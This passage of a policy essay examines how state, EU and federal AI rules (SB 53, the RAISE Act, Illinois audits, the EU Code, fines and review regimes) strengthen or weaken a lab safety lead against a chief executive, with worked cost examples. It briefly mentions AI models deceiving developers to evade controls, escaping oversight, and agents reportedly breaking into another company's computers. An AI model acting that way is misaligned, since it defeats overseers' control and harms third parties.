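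*Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that developers pause together after dangerous test results, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A chief executive could agree with that majority and still refuse to pause next week while a competitor carries on, so agreeing that caution is wise doesn't resolve the dispute.

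A rule that binds every lab weakens the chief executive's reason for refusing tests or a delay, because competitors have to run the same tests or wait the same number of weeks. The safety lead also doesn't have to argue about how far ahead the company is. If the chief executive was using rivals as an excuse, she would have to give a different reason for refusing.

Labs could try to agree on a delay among themselves, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) quotes a comment from a petition's website in which Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, mentions antitrust rules as one obstacle to coordination. Labs could obey a legal duty to delay without making such an agreement.

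How much a common rule helps depends on whom it covers. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, noted that a Californian bill would cover any AI developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. The bill would not cover a Chinese lab that did no business there. According to Axios, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued against slowing down at all, saying "We can't pause" because China would not.

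Bessent's argument is much stronger against a long halt than against a few weeks of testing. If American labs are several months ahead of Chinese ones, they can finish a six-week test and still be ahead. If the gap is six weeks, or if each test leads to another, his objection is serious even against a modest rule.

### An example with numbers

Imagine a lab with $40 billion in yearly revenue. Its safety lead wants six more weeks of testing before a release. The chief executive expects the delay to cost 5 per cent of six weeks' revenue, or about $231 million. She cares only about money, so she will delay if

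chance of a fine × size of the fine > cost of the delay

A $1 million fine would not change the chief executive's decision, because even if she were certain to pay it, it would be less than half a per cent of the cost of waiting. A fine of 3 per cent of yearly revenue would be $1.2 billion, and waiting would cost less than risking that fine if the chance of being fined were above about 19 per cent.

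She puts the chance at 10 per cent, which makes the expected fine $120 million, so she plans to launch. The safety lead then files a written objection that the lab must keep. The lawyers tell her that this raises the chance to 30 per cent, because a regulator is likely to read the objection and a court could treat it as proof that the company knew of the danger. The expected fine is now $360 million, and she delays. The objection has added $240 million to the expected cost of overriding the safety lead. If the fine were $1 million, it would have added $200,000.

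Now suppose the safety lead writes nothing, but 60 per cent of the $231 million cost of delay would come from rivals launching first. If a rule makes every lab wait, the cost falls to about $92 million, and a 10 per cent chance of a fine is enough to make the chief executive delay. If the rule covers only half of that competition, perhaps because some rivals are abroad, the cost is about $162 million and she launches.

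| Situation | Cost of delay | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, certain | $231 million | $1 million | Launch |
| $1.2 billion fine, 10% chance | $231 million | $120 million | Launch |
| Same fine, written objection raises the chance to 30% | $231 million | $360 million | Delay |
| Same fine, 10% chance, rule binds all rivals | $92 million | $120 million | Delay |
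| Same fine, 10% chance, rule misses half the competition | $162 million | $120 million | Launch |

Given the same figures, an executive might campaign without hypocrisy for a rule that she wouldn't follow alone. If she thinks six weeks of testing would save the company $150 million by preventing accidents, she'll refuse to delay alone at a cost of $231 million but support a common delay that costs $92 million.

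The example is much simplified. It assumes an immediate fine, whereas a real one might come after three years of litigation. If she discounts future money by 10 per cent a year, $1.2 billion in three years' time is worth roughly $900 million to her today, and the chance of a fine has to reach about 26 per cent before delay pays. The company might also settle for less.

The example also treats the chief executive and the company as if they had the same interests. In practice shareholders pay the fine, while she may get the credit for a successful launch and have left by the time a court rules. That would make her bolder, unless the law also penalised her personally. She might be more cautious if she thought about the accident itself, since the lawsuits after a catastrophe could cost far more than any fine. The figures also leave out her conscience and the safety lead's fear that a written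 objection will end his career.

All the inputs are guesses, including the 5 per cent. A lab that missed a large contract during those six weeks could lose far more than $231 million, and one with no close rival might lose almost nothing.

### When a duty gives leverage

The lab is fined only if someone discovers what it did, the authority brings a case, and a court agrees that it was a breach. Suppose the chances are 50 per cent for discovery, 60 per cent for a case and 60 per cent for a win in court. Multiplied together, they give an 18 per cent chance of a fine, just under the 19 per cent that would make delay worthwhile. A clearer rule that raised the chance of winning to 90 per cent would bring the total to 27 per cent, and the safety lead would get his six weeks. Because the chances multiply, a very low chance at one step keeps the total low even if the others are high.

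So the duty has to be specific. Two respectable experts could disagree in court about whether a lab took "reasonable care", but they would have much less room to disagree about whether it finished specified tests and recorded the results before release. Outsiders also have to be able to check for a breach, and a missing report is easier to prove than a bad judgment. Schelling makes the same point about bargaining, where staking a reputation on the outcome doesn't work if nobody can observe it.

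The enforcer must also be credible. *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) describes credible commitment as the ability to make promises and threats that other people believe. A chief executive probably won't believe a threat from an agency with five staff and no AI experts, or from one overseen by politicians who want the lab to hurry. The penalty has to be large compared with the cost of delay, or be something the lab can't avoid by paying, such as losing permission to sell.

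The decision also has to be slow enough. Six weeks is long enough for a safety lead to write an objection, for lawyers to read it and perhaps for an official to telephone. But labs make some of their most important decisions much faster. OpenAI's staff, for instance, have 30 minutes to decide whether a critical security alarm is false, which is too little time to involve a regulator. A law could still help with such decisions by settling some things in advance, such as who has to approve a restart and what they must write down first.

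### What lab employees have asked for

In September 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether such models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

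The signatories included Jan Leike, by then a former OpenAI employee, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. Keele's signature is slight evidence that a lab's lawyer can favour a legal duty. OpenAI opposed the bill and said it would slow innovation. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic supported the bill, so Anthropic's staff weren't rebelling against their employer, although the article presented the letter as a revolt.

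William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, two former OpenAI employees, had written to California's leaders a few weeks earlier. They said that companies had already promised most of what SB 1047 required, and that the bill would mainly hold them to those promises. It required developers to publish a safety protocol and protected employees who told the state's attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. Both men had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI, so they were not neutral. But if the allegation is true, an enforceable duty to follow internal procedures would have mattered, because nobody outside the company could enforce the rule it broke.

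Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and set up a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had about ten times as many signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they instead wanted the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter, which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks for an international effort to make a common pace possible, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

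Executives and safety staff both supported this letter. Amodei signed it, as did Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, and their companies endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. A chief executive and a safety lead who disagree about a particular model can still agree that waiting would be easier if every company had to do it.

An early count quoted by thezvi, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed the petition. Many staff have jobs unrelated to safety, and senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir made on the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous, even though Anthropic and OpenAI, where most of the signatories worked, endorsed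 the petition. This may be a sign that some lab staff would hesitate to report a violation.

The comments on that list describe the pressure inside the labs. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to prevent new risks and would eventually need more time. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition was pushing all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding oversight immediately. Others signed with reservations. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, warned that a badly designed attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI worried that companies might use regulation for their own benefit.

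The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted outside accountability for each company, which would help a safety lead in a dispute over a particular release. Those who signed the 2026 letter asked for common rules, which would help more when the dispute is about competition. Neither group asked for a safety lead to have the final say over a model. The signatories chose to speak up, so their views may not be typical of their colleagues'.

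### Doubts about the mechanisms

Some critics think outsiders focus too much on sympathetic people inside labs. Training a frontier model is so expensive that only companies promising very large returns can raise the money, and investors and suppliers of computing power can switch to other companies. If every decision depends on profit, the safety lead hardly matters, and lawmakers should simply regulate the company.

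The worked example is consistent with most of this. Its chief executive cares only about money, but she delays the release because the safety lead's objection tripled the chance of a fine. A regulator knows far less about an unreleased model than the safety lead does, so even a law aimed entirely at the company will work better if someone inside writes down the problem.

The critics' stronger point is that a company under heavy financial pressure will also try to weaken proposed laws. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, Axios reported.

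A different worry is that the legal minimum will become the maximum. A safety lead who used to win eight weeks of testing by persuasion might get only four once the law requires four, because the chief executive can end the discussion by saying that the company complies. Companies in other industries have sometimes created the positions and documents that a law required without changing their decisions.

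This could well happen with a law that lists particular tests. Legislators could instead require a lab to deal with any serious danger it finds, which would cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. But breaches of such a broad duty are harder to prove in court, so a fine is less likely. Even a low legal minimum would help safety staff who currently get very little, as Leike's team at OpenAI reportedly did with computing power. A safety lead who already gets more than the law would require could lose some of it.

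The chief executive may also be more cautious than the safety lead, which is plausible at Anthropic given Amodei's calls for a slowdown. In such a lab, a legal duty on the company would mainly help the chief executive resist pressure from investors and impatient colleagues. It could also hinder the chief executive if both leaders thought the real danger was one the required tests didn't cover.

A law that gave power to the safety lead personally would be riskier, because the next safety lead might be more eager to launch than the chief executive, particularly if an earlier, less careful chief executive had hired them.

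## Do laws that hold a lab to its own safety framework help the safety lead?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union does something similar through its AI Act and a Code of Practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A safety lead who thinks the framework forbids a release can argue that it would be illegal, or soon will be. But the lab writes the framework and can usually rewrite it, so this argument ranges from strong to very weak.

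### What the laws require

The three American laws use nearly identical definitions. They apply to companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Only companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue, need a safety framework. A new lab that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would not need one, though it would still have to report serious incidents and would be forbidden to mislead people about its risks.

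The frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without real human supervision, or escape the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a risk can be catastrophic under California law and still fall well below OpenAI's threshold. That may be one reason OpenAI keeps a separate document for legal purposes.

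Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the state laws. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains the European duties to lab staff.

| Law | Labs covered | Main duties | Internal deployment | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the framework duty | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report at each release; report critical incidents within 15 days | Covered, with risk summaries to the state about every three months | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
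| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same framework and release report; report incidents within 72 hours; register every two years | Covered by the framework | Office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same framework and release report; report incidents within 72 hours; register yearly; pay for a yearly independent audit | Covered, with risk summaries to the state about every three months | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
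| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | At least 10^25 operations, for models deployed in the EU | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents; signatories of the Code also write a framework and use outside evaluators | Partly; the Act's definition leaves out models used only for research or development before sale | European Commission; 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

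Two other Californian bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with outside checks on AI companies. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither version required a frontier lab to hire an assessor. They could still help a safety lead indirectly, because a lab that wanted the legal defence would have a reason to satisfy the certifier, and a register would make it easier to find a competent auditor.

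None of the state laws names a test that a lab must run. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists ten topics on which a lab must describe its "approach". They include how the lab decides whether a model is dangerous, how it applies safeguards, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its danger assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. A lab could meet several of these requirements by honestly describing a thin approach. For instance, Latham & Watkins call the California and New York requirement on outside assessors a "self-described policy commitment".

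New York originally went further. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises the first version, enacted in December 2025, as prohibiting releases that posed a risk of critical harm. An amendment signed in March 2026 repealed and replaced that text. The section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover transparency, reporting, registration and rulemaking, but none mentions a ban on dangerous releases. If the ban has gone, a New York safety lead has lost the one argument that didn't depend on the lab's own safety framework.

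Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether New York's law demands more than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks the two states require identical, while Kodama and Chen describe New York's as more detailed. Kodama and Chen published their guide two months before the governor signed the amendment, which might explain the difference. New York has also given a new office in its financial regulator the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Depending on how far that power extends, the office may be able to settle some unclear points without new legislation.

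The laws help the safety lead even before a model is released. The lead's position is usually weakest during internal deployment, and California requires the framework to cover that stage, including the risk that a model will evade the lab's oversight. The lab must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries stay confidential, but the safety lead can tell the chief executive that officials will read about the risk from a model unknown outside the lab, though possibly three months late.

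The duty to report incidents helps less. In California, a critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or actual catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face, doesn't automatically meet any of these conditions. Near misses are often a safety lead's best evidence, and a lab may be able to legally withhold many of them from the state.

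The European Code covers more kinds of incidents. Its signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to property or the environment within 15 days, even if nobody dies.

### An argument over one more month

Suppose a lab's framework promises eight weeks of testing before any release to see whether the model can help with biological weapons. After four weeks, the results are worrying but inconclusive. The safety lead wants to use the remaining four weeks, but the chief executive wants to release the model on Monday because a rival has just launched something similar.

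In California, the safety lead can say that a release on Monday would break the law as well as company policy. Without the law, he could cite only company policy. He can add that the lab must publish, by release day, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the steps it took under the framework. Because the law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, the lab would have to disclose in that summary that it had stopped halfway.

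The chief executive can't lawfully reply that the fine is small and the company will pay it, at least not if the breach is clear, and the general counsel should object if she tries. But the chief executive has several better replies:

- The framework may let her accept the remaining risk. If it does, she can stop the testing and still comply, provided that she follows the procedure for accepting risk.
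- She can change the framework.
- She can give the model to selected outsiders first. Under the Californian law a lab doesn't "deploy" a model by sharing it mainly for development or evaluation, so the release report isn't yet due. She couldn't honestly describe a thousand paying customers as evaluators, but ten partners might be arguable.
- She can keep using the model inside the lab, if the framework allows that, while the testing goes on. This would give the safety lead his month and the company much of the benefit.

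The law adds very little to the argument if the framework promises testing only "as appropriate", because the safety lead can think another month is appropriate while the chief executive thinks four weeks were enough. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve published frameworks scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Most labs rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", so a prosecutor has no clear limit to show a court.

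Even when the framework is clear, money still matters to a chief executive who doubts she would be caught. For the imaginary lab with $40 billion in yearly revenue that loses 5 per cent of its sales during a delay, four more weeks would cost about $154 million. To match that, California would have to prove 154 violations at the maximum penalty of $1 million each. Nobody has settled whether a violation is the whole decision to release, each missing test, or each day on the market, but 154 is a lot on most readings.

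New York's law will let the safety lead make much the same case from January 2027. Its penalties rise to $3 million after the first violation, so it would take about 52 violations for them to match the cost of delay. A specialised office will share the work with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This difference is more useful than the penalties, because a chief executive might take more notice of officials who deal with her company all year than of an attorney general whose staff also pursue landlords and drug companies.

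In Illinois, the safety lead will be able to tell the chief executive from 2028 that an outside auditor will read his objection and ask why she overruled it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check each year whether the lab followed the rules, with access to all materials reasonably necessary. The auditor must describe every material departure from the requirements, explain the reasons and suggest improvements. The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

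The auditor must also assess how the lab has chosen and "empowered" the senior people responsible for following the rules. Latham & Watkins take this to mean that auditors will look at whether those people have enough authority and resources. If so, a safety lead whose requests for computing power were always refused could expect the refusals to appear in an audit. This is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing who wins disputes inside the lab, but the auditor can only report that a safety lead lacks authority or resources and can't order the lab to provide more.

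The chief executive can reply that the audit comes too late. If the lab releases its model in February and the auditor reports in December, customers will have been using it for ten months. The auditor also judges whether the lab "substantially" complied, which leaves room for small departures, and not whether the model was safe. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes the audit as going significantly further than the other two states. The audit would probably affect a company that expects to release several models a year, since the December report would arrive just before the next argument over a release.

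Auditors may be too friendly to the labs. Illinois forbids the lab and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the results. But the lab chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because ordinary auditors know little about AI safety and safety researchers have seldom done formal audits. A shortage could let good auditors be blunt, because they would have plenty of other clients, or it could leave every lab with the same two overworked firms.

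The safety lead's strongest argument for testing time comes from the European Code, which recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release. The Code also calls for evaluators to have enough staff, enough computing power and deep access to the model, and for independent outside evaluators to test each new frontier model. A safety lead at a lab that has signed the Code can therefore cite the 20-day figure when asking for time, instead of having to come up with one.

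The chief executive can answer that 20 days is a recommendation. The Code also exempts a lab from hiring outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and she may claim that this one is. Or the company can leave the Code and show another way that it complies with the AI Act, as Meta has to do because it never signed. Labs that do this have to explain their methods in more detail and, according to European guidelines, may get more requests for information. She could also release the model in America on Monday and in Europe a month later, which would satisfy European law but give the safety lead very little of what he wanted.

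European fines are large enough to affect whether waiting is the cheaper choice. The maximum fine, 3 per cent of revenue, would be $1.2 billion for the imaginary lab, so waiting four weeks would be cheaper if the chance of that fine were above about 13 per cent. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, which a lab cannot avoid by paying.

### The lab can rewrite its promises

The chief executive's most troublesome reply is that she will change the framework. In California, a lab must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois will apply the same rule from 2028, and New York's amended law closely follows California's.

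A chief executive could therefore try to cut the promised testing from eight weeks to four, release the model, and explain the change three weeks later, but it isn't clear that this would work. California requires a lab to write, follow and publish one framework, so the safety lead could argue that the published version binds the lab until a new one replaces it. The chief executive could answer that a 30-day deadline for publishing a change makes no sense unless the change can take effect before it is published. Both readings seem plausible, and a careful general counsel would probably advise her to publish the change before acting on it.

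The justification has to be honest, because the law forbids misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk. If the chief executive shortened the testing because a rival had launched, she couldn't lawfully claim that new research had made the longer test unnecessary. But she could give the real reason, and some chief executives wouldn't be embarrassed to.

The European Code is stricter. Stelling and colleagues point out that it requires signatories to supply frameworks that meet set criteria for managing risk, so a lab can't remove whatever it finds inconvenient. When a lab updates its framework, it must record what changed and why, and send the new text within five business days to the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. A lab should go ahead with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. The lab still sets its own criteria for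 acceptable risk, but an official can question them.

A dispute about Anthropic in May 2025, before any of these laws applied, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a lab has broken a promise or properly changed it. In September 2023, Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined two levels of danger and promised to define another, ASL-4, by the time the company reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not fully define ASL-4.

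Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was true, but the original promise had also included detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching the level, and these were missing. Obsolete first reported that Anthropic hadn't flagged the change, then corrected the article because a marked-up copy of the policy linked from Anthropic's website discussed it.

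Anthropic can reasonably defend the change, because its understanding of the risks had improved since 2023 and it followed its own procedure for changing the policy. Still, a journalist looking for the change had trouble finding it. Anthropic rewrote its policy but is not known to have overridden a safety lead, since nobody has identified one who wanted to hold back Opus 4 until the company had defined ASL-4.

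A law like California's would have required Anthropic to publish a justification within 30 days of the 2024 revision if the change was material, which would have made the change easier to find. But by May 2025 the law would have held the company to the newer policy, so a safety lead who relied on the 2023 promise would have lost the dispute. He would have needed to object in October 2024, when nobody had an ASL-3 model to sell and the issue may have seemed hypothetical.

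The same thing could happen under the present law. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and the law required the company to explain the change. Stelling and colleagues found that other labs had also weakened some commitments without clear reasons, and that outsiders often couldn't tell a sensible update from a retreat. A published justification helps with that problem, and the safety lead can argue about its wording before it goes out.

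California law could protect a framework from quick changes, because it requires a lab to describe how it updates its framework and to follow the framework it has published. If the framework requires the board to approve changes, a chief executive who changes it alone has arguably broken the law. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were to propose changes, and the board was to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Read literally, this gave the officer something close to a veto, although the chief executive might have been able to appoint a different officer.

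OpenAI's chief executive decides on changes to its safety framework after hearing from an advisory group, so a similar argument would give its safety lead little more than a right to be consulted. The chief executive may not need to change the framework at all, since it has an exception for when rivals have weaker safeguards, and using that exception would count as following the framework.

A safety lead therefore has most to gain when the lab writes or reviews the framework. One clear sentence about how long a test must last could help more than months of argument later. But the general counsel will also see that the sentence matters, and may want to remove it so that the lab can't be accused of violating it. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks at a single point in time, so their scores don't show whether legal duties have made the wording vaguer. Lawyers usually prefer commitments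 they know the lab can keep, however, so these laws will probably hurt the safety lead most often during drafting.

### When a false statement becomes illegal

Whether or not a lab's framework is strict, California's law also prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also can't mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, but a statement made in good faith isn't a violation if it was reasonable at the time.

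The exception gives the safety lead some influence. Suppose the chief executive plans to tell customers that the new model has passed every test the framework requires. If nobody has told her otherwise, a false statement might be an honest mistake. But once the safety lead has written to her that four weeks of testing are missing, she can hardly claim good faith. His memo doesn't stop the release, but it makes it risky for her to release the model and claim that nothing is wrong.

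The rule might not cover a false statement made only to colleagues, such as Sam Altman's alleged remark to Mira Murati about legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo. California's law doesn't explicitly require the statement to be public, but a court might doubt that a company can mislead itself. The rule would apply much more clearly if the company later falsely claimed in public that it had followed its review process.

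Publicly traded companies face a further risk because American securities law forbids them to knowingly or recklessly deceive investors about facts that matter to them. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce this rule, and investors can sue for their losses. The rule has applied to Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, for more than twenty years, and it applies to any other lab that lists its shares.

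An even tougher rule covers a company's prospectus, the document that offers its shares to investors. If a prospectus contains an important false statement, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the executives who signed the registration documents can also be personally liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. The rule would apply to a description of the company's safety process, just as it does to a sales figure, if the description was definite enough and mattered to investors.

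A listed lab's chief executive who tells investors that a model is safe after receiving a worrying memo from the safety lead is in a somewhat similar position to Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle charges that they had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. According to the regulator, they assured the public that the plane was safe after its first fatal crash, although an internal review had already found a safety problem with its flight-control system. Neither Boeing nor Muilenburg admitted the charges.

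Shareholder claims can be far larger than California's fines. If a listed lab worth $500 billion lied about its testing and its shares fell 4 per cent when investors found out, the loss would be $20 billion. Investors who bought a tenth of the shares after the lie could sue for up to $2 billion. Companies usually settle such claims for a small fraction of the amount, but even 5 per cent would be $100 million, a hundred times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

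Securities law protects investors, so it gives a safety lead only limited help. A chief executive who overrides the safety lead and describes the decision accurately hasn't misled investors. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously", and a company generally doesn't have to reveal every internal disagreement. If investors are happy with a risky launch and nothing goes wrong, they have no loss to sue over.

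A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on false statements gives labs a reason to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk, particularly when their views go against prevailing opinion. The objection is fair for the part of the law covering interviews and blog posts. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith weakens it somewhat, and a lab can't stay silent in its framework or its release reports. But Anthropic's staff have been unusually frank in public about the danger they see in their own work, and a company lawyer could now give them several reasons to stop.

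### What has been enforced

The enforcement record is short because most of these laws are new. New York's and Illinois's laws don't apply before 2027, so nobody can yet have paid a penalty for breaching their safety duties. California's has applied for less than a year. In Europe, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026. It can first demand documents and information, and it can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. The company has to answer accurately, usually drawing in part on the safety lead's records, even though a request isn't a finding that it has done anything wrong.

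California has few ways to detect violations on its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law includes no systematic check on whether labs comply, so the attorney general will depend on news reports, tips from employees and his own suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the text of the law supports its argument. Governor Gavin Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

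According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments to the state's law removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Illinois has now passed a law requiring audits from 2028. The published Illinois report will describe whether a lab followed its safety framework, and a lab that operates in both states probably uses the same framework in each. The lab could therefore give California's attorney general evidence that California's law doesn't require.

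Chief executives don't yet have a long line of court decisions from which to predict the legal consequences of an override. A chief executive may assume that a busy attorney general won't sue a large Californian employer over four missing weeks of tests, or she may worry that he would like to make an example of the first clear case. The safety lead can encourage that worry by keeping good records. California also requires a lab that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, so the state could ask for it long after the model went on sale.

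Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on warnings from lab employees. Both reports will be anonymized and aggregated, so they may show that several safety staff complained to the state, but not which lab they worked for or whether anyone listened.

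## What changes when a government can stop a release or a training run?

If the only penalty is a fine, a chief executive can compare it with what the lab would lose by waiting and decide to release the model anyway. If officials block the release, she can't release it even if she overrules the safety lead. She needs the officials' approval, so the argument inside the lab shifts from whether to obey the law to what to tell the government.

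### The safety lead's memo and the application

The imaginary lab from earlier has $40 billion in yearly revenue and loses about $38 million in sales for each week it delays a model. Its safety lead wants six more weeks of tests. This time the law requires government approval, and each review takes four weeks.

If the chief executive runs the tests and then applies, the six-week delay costs her about $231 million. If she applies now and the officials refuse, she has to run the tests and go through a second review, and the ten-week delay costs about $385 million. Applying now is cheaper on average as long as the chance of refusal is below 60 per cent.

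Suppose officials would refuse 30 per cent of the time if they saw only the lab's summary, and 80 per cent of the time if they also read the safety lead's memo. Applying now has an expected cost of $115 million without the memo, so she applies. With the memo, the expected cost is $308 million, so she runs the tests first. The memo changes her decision only if officials see it, so she and the safety lead will probably argue about whether to include it in the application.

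The review also gives the safety lead four weeks for testing. The lab can't release the model during that time, so the testing doesn't cause the lab to lose any more sales.

A block takes effect at once, whereas a fine may follow years of litigation. The lab has to go to court to challenge the block, and it loses revenue while it argues. Officials can stop a safe model as easily as a dangerous one, so mistakes are expensive. Training is harder to police than release, because a release is public, while a training run takes place inside the lab's data centres and officials mostly know only what the lab reports about it.

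### Voluntary testing in the United States

At first, American officials had access to AI models but no power to stop them. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, and the two older ones had by then been renegotiated to fit President Trump's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

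CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that no lab has released. Labs often send a version with weaker safeguards so that the testers can find out what the model can do. But The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* points out that the companies can withdraw at any time, and that CAISI can't demand documents or delay a release. These agreements give a safety lead a second opinion on some dangers, but the chief executive can ignore that opinion.

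The White House became more interested in release decisions after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners, and the White House opposed a plan to expand the group. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that risked worsening its already bad relationship with the government.

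Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) sets out what remained:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, leads work on a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
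- A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered, and may give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.
- Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August and was still keeping it secret on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and who may read it. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework exempts open-source models and limits lab employees' use of a new model during the 30-day review.

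If the report is accurate, the framework applies to internal deployment as well as release. But the limit on employees' use of a model could hinder the safety lead, because safety staff need to use a model to test it. It is unclear from the report whether the framework makes an exception for them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

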